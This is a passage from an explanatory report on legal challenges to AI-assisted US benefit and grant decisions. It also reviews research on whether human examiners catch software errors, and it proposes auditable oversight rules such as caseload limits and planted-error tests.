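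Section 701(a)(2) excludes matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Courts read this exclusion narrowly, and Ruth's statute lists conditions that a judge can apply. The exclusion matters more where Congress set no standard. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) presumes that courts cannot review a refusal to enforce the law against someone, and *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) applied the exclusion to how an agency spent a lump sum from Congress. A veteran who got no call from a nurse because of a low health score would probably lose on this ground. The exclusion usually does not block constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Court refused to review under the APA whether the CIA had good reason to dismiss an employee, but let his constitutional claims proceed.

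### Suing over the OMB memorandum

Even if Ruth proves that her agency never tested the fraud score and refused her the human review that the 2025 memorandum calls for, the memorandum creates no rights for her or any other member of the public. That disclaimer is in a footnote about what should happen if a court blocks part of the text, so OMB evidently thought a lawsuit was possible.

An APA plaintiff must show that a final agency action harmed her and was "not in accordance with law". She does not need a personal right under the memorandum, so the disclaimer alone does not defeat her claim. Her larger problem is that the memorandum probably isn't "law" in this sense. Under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), an agency's rule has the force of law only if it affects individual rights and obligations, rests on a power granted by Congress and follows the required procedures. OMB had instructions from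 Congress, but it addressed the memorandum to agencies and disclaimed any effect on the public.

OMB can also end a dispute by withdrawing the document. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the D.C. Circuit threw out an order against a different OMB memorandum, which had paused a wide range of grants and loans, because the case became moot when OMB rescinded the memorandum. A suit to enforce the 2024 duty to give notice in future cases would also have become moot in April 2025.

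As of early December 2026, no court appears to have relied on either AI memorandum in deciding a case, so claimants have to use them indirectly.

### Three indirect routes

*Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) established that agencies must follow their own binding rules. Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. Regulations required the board to use its own judgment. He alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to try to prove that the list had settled his case in advance.

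If a regulation requires examiners to decide for themselves and the agency makes them follow a list generated by a model, Ruth can make Accardi's argument. But she would have to prove that the agency did this. Accardi lost in 1955, when the Supreme Court accepted a finding that the board members had reached their own decision, as they had testified.

The principle is much weaker for internal guidance. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was ineligible for benefits and did not suggest that she apply in writing, although the agency's manual required that advice. She lost some benefits because she applied late. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force and did not bind the agency. The AI memorandum has a further weakness under *Accardi* because it was written by OMB, not by the agency that decided Ruth's claim. Her case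 would be much stronger if that agency had promised human review in its own regulations.

Ruth could also argue that the agency's departure from its policy is evidence that it acted arbitrarily. In *INS v. Yang* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that an agency that has announced and followed a general policy could act unlawfully by irrationally departing from it, even if the agency was free not to adopt the policy. Suppose the agency's public inventory states that an investigator examines every flagged claim, but its logs show that nobody opened hers. The agency would then have to explain the difference. This is probably the most promising use of the memoranda, because Ruth does not have to argue that they are law. The argument is weaker if the agency never had a settled practice, or if its Chief AI Officer issued a reasoned waiver.

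The statutes behind the memoranda offer a third, narrow route. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires agencies to post plans for following OMB's guidance, and a 2022 statute requires the inventories. Neither gives an applicant a right to human review. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to take a specific step the law requires, so a group might sue over a missing plan or inventory. In July 2025 a federal judge ordered OMB to restore a public database of spending decisions that Congress had required it to maintain. A similar order would get the plan or inventory posted, which might help Ruth discover the tool but would not reopen her claim.

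### Grants and the Tucker Act

The statute behind a benefit program often names the court that hears challenges. Social Security claimants go to a federal district court, while veterans appeal to a specialised court. People who lose grants have a harder time working out where to sue.

The APA waives the government's immunity from many suits, but not from suits for money damages or for relief that another statute forbids. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money and has no general power to issue injunctions. If a grant counts as a contract, a district judge may be unable to restore it.

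In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court put on hold a Massachusetts judge's order that had temporarily barred the government from ending education grants. The order also required the government to pay what was past due and to keep paying. The majority thought the government was likely to show that the APA did not allow a district judge to enforce a contractual duty to pay. ABA Journal's *Suits seeking continued US funding will likely be routed* reported that the vote was five to four and that the ruling let the administration freeze $65 million while eight states pursued their case.

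The Supreme Court went further that August in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). The trial judge had set aside the termination of research grants linked to DEI, worth $783 million according to Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog. The justices paused that part of the judgment because the APA did not give the judge jurisdiction over claims "based on" the grants, but they left in place his ruling against the agency's internal guidance. Both votes were five to four, and only Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in the majority both times.

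Under her position, if the humanities endowment had adopted DOGE's ChatGPT prompt as formal guidance, a district judge could have struck down the prompt under the APA, but the grants it flagged would have stayed cancelled. The grantees would then have had to sue for their money in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally does not apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to grant terminations. They would have had to argue that their agreements forbade the cancellations, and even an absurd method of choosing which grants to cancel might not have mattered.

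A grantee also cannot pursue both cases at once, because the Court of Federal Claims may not hear a suit while another based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere. Claims in that court have a six-year time limit, which could run out during a long case in district court.

McMahon kept the humanities case under the test from *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), which depends on the source of the plaintiff's right and the relief the plaintiff wants. The grantees relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, not on their agreements. They asked her to void the cancellations, and her order expressly does not require immediate payment. She also reasoned that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment or equal protection claims of this kind, so the government's position would have left the grantees with no court to decide them. She read the two Supreme Court orders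 as emergency rulings about APA claims.

The government disputed this in October 2026, when it asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to overturn a ruling that restored nearly $2.7 billion to Harvard. Its lawyer argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that any right to the funds came from contracts. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) described the judges as skeptical. The argument has some force against an order to pay, but less against an order that only voids an unconstitutional decision, because somebody has to be able to rule on the constitutional question.

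| What the grantee argues | Where the claim probably belongs | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|
| The government broke the agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| Ending this grant was arbitrary under the APA | Not a district court, on Justice Barrett's view | Nothing under the APA; money if the agreement was also broken |
| The policy behind the terminations was arbitrary | District court | An order setting the policy aside |
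| The termination was unconstitutional or unauthorised | District court, as McMahon held | An order voiding the termination |

Lower courts have drawn the line in different places. An Illinois judge sent a dispute over two education grants to the Court of Federal Claims but thought jurisdiction over the First Amendment claims likely remained, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*. In August 2026, in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*, the full D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped the EPA from ending climate grants. The decision rested on a claim that the EPA had probably violated the statute that funded the grants. The judges must have thought they had jurisdiction, but they did not explain why or mention the Tucker Act.

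The government asked the Supreme Court on November 2 to review that decision. *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the petition's first question is which court can hear the case, and that the justices had not decided by December 3 whether to take it.

The Court of Federal Claims may also help some applicants who never had a grant agreement. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US*, Moore (2026) let more than 300 restaurants and other businesses continue a suit there over unpaid applications to a relief fund. If software wrongly rejected an application under a statute that required payment, the applicant might be able to sue for the money itself.

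### What a judge can order

Section 706 requires judges to consider whether an agency's mistake did any harm. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court put the burden of showing harm on the person challenging the decision. If the fraud score was wrong but an examiner had independently confirmed that Ruth earned too much, she would probably lose.

If Ruth wins, the judge normally sets the decision aside and sends the case back to the agency (a remand). If the agency had stopped an existing allowance, the payments should resume, at least until it acts again, but if it had denied a new claim, Ruth only becomes an applicant again. Judges sometimes award Social Security benefits directly when the evidence allows just one result, but they usually leave the decision to the agency. They may also send a rule back without cancelling it if the defect looks fixable and cancellation would be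 too disruptive.

A court order that covered only Ruth would leave the model in use for everyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. Judges may still give complete relief to the plaintiffs, and class actions remain available. The Court did not decide whether the APA lets a judge set aside a policy for everyone.

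Software can make a class action easier because the agency has treated many people the same way. In the humanities case, the government argued that a court would have to examine whether each grant concerned DEI. McMahon disagreed and allowed the class action, because the government had cancelled the grants based on the label, whether or not it was accurate. Ruth might find it harder to bring a class action if examiners in some offices questioned the score while those in others accepted it. The agency would then argue that hundreds of examiners had each made their own decisions.

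People can rarely get compensation for the harm itself. The APA does not allow damages, and the Supreme Court now almost never allows suits against individual federal officials for constitutional violations. If the agency eventually approved Ruth's claim, she could receive back payments, but nothing for the flat she lost while waiting. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, the government may have to pay her lawyer if its position was not substantially justified.

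A plaintiff who wins an injunction may still have to wait for the money. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the First Circuit barred the EPA and other agencies from mass freezes but held that judges could not order the agencies to pay. The agencies had already ended some of the grants, and climate groups' money remained frozen under a separate agreement. State humanities councils had won a preliminary injunction in Oregon, but the Federation of State Humanities Councils' *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) stated that they still had not received their federal funds a year after the grant terminations.

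If Ruth wins, an examiner will most likely look at her claim again. The agency may correct the score, write better reasons and deny her again. Her lawyer should therefore ask the judge to order the agency to disclose the score and let her respond to it before the new decision, because otherwise the same model could process the same file.

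## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

When a court sends Ruth Keller's claim back to the agency, another examiner may see the same drafted denial. The new review helps her only if this examiner notices what is wrong with the draft. The Blueprint, the OMB memoranda, and the food aid and Medicare rules all rely on a human reviewer to notice such errors.

The examiner may fail because she trusts the software too much (automation bias) or follows it only when it agrees with what she already thought. She may also lack the time or documents to check it. Even if she sees a mistake, she may have no power to correct it or may fear blame for doing so. The training that OMB requires might help with the first two problems, but it does not help when the system has locked the result.

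### Wrong suggestions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested people whose work resembles that of Ruth's examiner. In mid-2025 they gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about food aid rules. The questions were hard because the researchers modelled them on errors found in official reviews of SNAP cases. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

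Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96 percent of the time scored about 76 percent. Those whose chatbot was right only 53 to 73 percent of the time scored 57 percent, still better than the control group. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds, so caseworkers missed questions they could probably have answered correctly alone.

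The experiment measured automation bias among caseworkers who could not easily check the suggestions, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. An examiner who could consult the policy manual might do better. Unlike examiners, these caseworkers help people apply for benefits and do not decide who gets them.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Few real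 products would go from perfect to wrong 30 percent of the time, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic. The decline is still worrying because these were specialists looking at the image themselves.

### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers also overrule software that is right. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot made no mistakes answered only 65 percent of the hardest questions correctly. That was far above the control group's 22 percent, but they would have scored 100 percent by copying every suggestion. An agency that responds to automation bias by telling staff to distrust the software may therefore cause different errors.

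Some people accept advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, and none showed a general automation bias. In the second, people were more willing to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not replicate that result. The researchers had run it soon after a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which they thought had made officials more alert to discrimination.

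The Los Angeles results do not directly contradict these findings, because a caseworker who only partly remembers a rule about medical deductions may rely on a chatbot more than an official would when judging a person's character.

In an early study of risk scores, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would get into trouble before trial. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but they could not tell when the score was wrong, and they used it in racially biased ways. Research on actual judges is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. It also describes a study of 62 judges, which suggests that the quality of an override depends on the information behind it. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently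 because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although addresses did little to predict how defendants would behave.

### Where people and software did better together

The first good evidence from a public agency came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had shown child-welfare staff some miscalculated risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The study did not measure whether any child was safer as a result.

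*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Children in the group with visible scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, even though the teams did not investigate more families overall. The effect on a broader index of harm was small and only just statistically significant.

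The social workers did not simply follow the score. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score let the teams spend less effort on the family's history and pay more attention to what had changed. The law did not allow a trial in which the score decided alone, but Grimon and Mills estimated from their data that it would have done worse than the teams. Their trial measured the results of the teams and the score together, which is what matters to a family, but it did not measure how many wrong scores the teams caught.

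*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the task closest to checking a drafted decision. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the debt collector, but only after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this check and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone. Others used a language model that gave a recommendation on each requirement, linked to passages the software had found in the court filings.

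The aided students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 percent less time on each requirement. They caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students judged correctly. Where a collector had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students caught 94 percent of the defects with help and 61 percent without it. They caught only half of the six gaps in the proof of who owned the debt, with or without help. Students can quickly compare a date with a highlighted line, but a quotation does not supply the reasoning needed to follow a debt through several sales.

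Reading the source can be enough to catch a bad summary. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary had "called out something completely different". This is one second-hand story, but it suggests why a reviewer who sees only the summary is much less able to catch such an error.

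Sensibly designed tools do not always help. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. Its questions were better than those in old case files, and the officials liked it. But in a randomised trial on past cases, officials without the tool performed just as well and worked just as quickly. An agency that had only compared the tool with its old files, or only asked its staff, would have concluded that the tool worked.

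### Time, authority and blame

None of these experiments varied the caseload, so the evidence on time is indirect. Worledge and colleagues estimate that lawyers at the Los Angeles court get about four minutes for a case file that averages 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The students who worked without AI caught 73 percent of such defects. They had both more time and a checklist, so it is unclear which made the difference.

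Laboratory studies provide almost no evidence about whether reviewers have the authority to change a decision, because participants can always change the answer. The cases are better evidence on this point. In Arkansas, the nurse who visited a disabled person could not change the tier that the software assigned, so even a vigilant nurse could not have corrected an error.

Fear of blame is the least studied of the five problems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses Avola, a Dutch tool that helps decide benefit claims, and argues that caseworkers who formally have the final say may still feel compelled to accept its output. The paper infers this from the official description and does not measure it. The pressure is easier to see in some procedures, because a tired official has a good reason to agree if only disagreement requires a memo. Staff at the Department of Housing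 and Urban Development reportedly had to justify disagreeing with the AI's recommendations on regulations, and Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and Green objects that an agency can avoid these restrictions by having a person sign off on the decisions. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to overrule the software, but he thinks people mostly use that discretion badly. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. They usually assume that explaining the software's output will help, but in several experiments explanations made people trust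 wrong output more.

Green's second argument, a political one, is that requiring human review makes a poor tool look safe enough to buy and gives the agency someone to blame. His example is a man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

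Green's reading of the evidence now looks too pessimistic. He knew of the Allegheny study and treated it as an exception, but the Colorado trial and the court experiment had similar results. His political argument still holds because it does not depend on reviewers being bad at their work. He argues that even perfect reviewers could not fix a tool that an agency should never have used, and the humanities grants case illustrates this. OPM's 2026 advice on hiring, which can allow human review to replace testing, comes close to the loophole he described.

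Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share much of this diagnosis but draw a different lesson. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they add a person to supply whatever the software lacks and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. They want the rule to state what the person is for. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain the decision must understand the system but doesn't need the power to change the result, and one who is there to take the blame doesn't need that power or understanding.

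They would then regulate the whole arrangement, as federal agencies already do for trains, nuclear reactors and some medical devices. Railway rules, for example, require designers to write down their assumptions about how operators will perform, so that people can later compare them with how operators actually perform. The analogy is weak in one respect, because people notice when a train passes a stop signal, but a wrongful denial looks exactly like a correct one until the claimant appeals.

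Green proposes a stricter requirement. Agencies would have to show that the person and the tool do better together, first through experiments and then through monitoring, and get public approval before using the tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, lists the setups an experiment should compare: a person alone, a person with a prediction, a person with a prediction and linked evidence, and a system that passes uncertain cases to a person or asks for more information.

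The software alone belongs on that list too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76 percent and doctors without one 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. If Ruth's agency got results like these and considered only accuracy, it would remove the examiner. Crootof and colleagues can explain why it might keep the examiner anyway, since Ruth may deserve to have a person hear her and account for the result. But the agency could no longer describe the examiner as protection against mistakes.

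### A requirement that an agency could fail

OMB's call for "suitable" oversight is too vague to test. A testable rule must name quantities that an auditor can check. The figures below are invented for a program like Ruth's.

| What the rule fixes | Possible requirement | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | At most 30 drafted denials per examiner per day | When each file was opened and closed |
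| Access to the file | The examiner records a provisional view from the medical records before seeing the draft | The order of events in the system log |
| Authority | The examiner can reverse the draft alone, and must give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Corrections that the system or a manager blocked |
| Overturn rate | The agency reports reversals by office, along with the results of later appeals | Whether the reversals were right |
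| Planted errors | Examiners catch at least 40 of 50 altered drafts each quarter | The share they caught, by type of error |

The caseload figure has some basis in the court experiment, where the assistants who prepared the correct answers took about 14 minutes a case, or 30 cases in a seven-hour day. At 60 files a day, the Fresno office in the earlier example would have seven minutes for each. Medical files may well need more than 14 minutes.

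The overturn rate is the easiest figure for agencies to collect, but on its own it is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose examiners in Tulsa and Fresno each review 1,000 drafted denials and reverse 20, or 2 percent. In Tulsa the software made 20 mistakes and the examiners caught them all. In Fresno it made 200, because the scanned records there were worse, and the examiners caught 20. The overturn rates are identical, but Fresno sends out 180 wrongful denials. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding, and both offices would fail that test even though Tulsa's examiners caught every mistake.

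An auditor can distinguish the two by planting errors in 50 drafts in each office, perhaps by leaving out a surgeon's letter or misstating an income, and stopping any that reviewers miss before they reach a claimant. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If Tulsa catches all 50 and Fresno catches 5, Fresno's detection rate is 10 percent. Dividing its 20 correct reversals by 0.10 gives an estimate of 200 mistakes in the original drafts. With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 460. The estimate also assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the auditor plants only obvious mistakes, the test will overstate the office's detection rate.

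The agency would have to repeat the exercise, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. The agency would also need to check files that examiners don't see, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. Government auditors already check a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter, including ones that nobody appealed. A similar sample in Ruth's program should include claims that the fraud score has only delayed, since no examiner has decided them yet.
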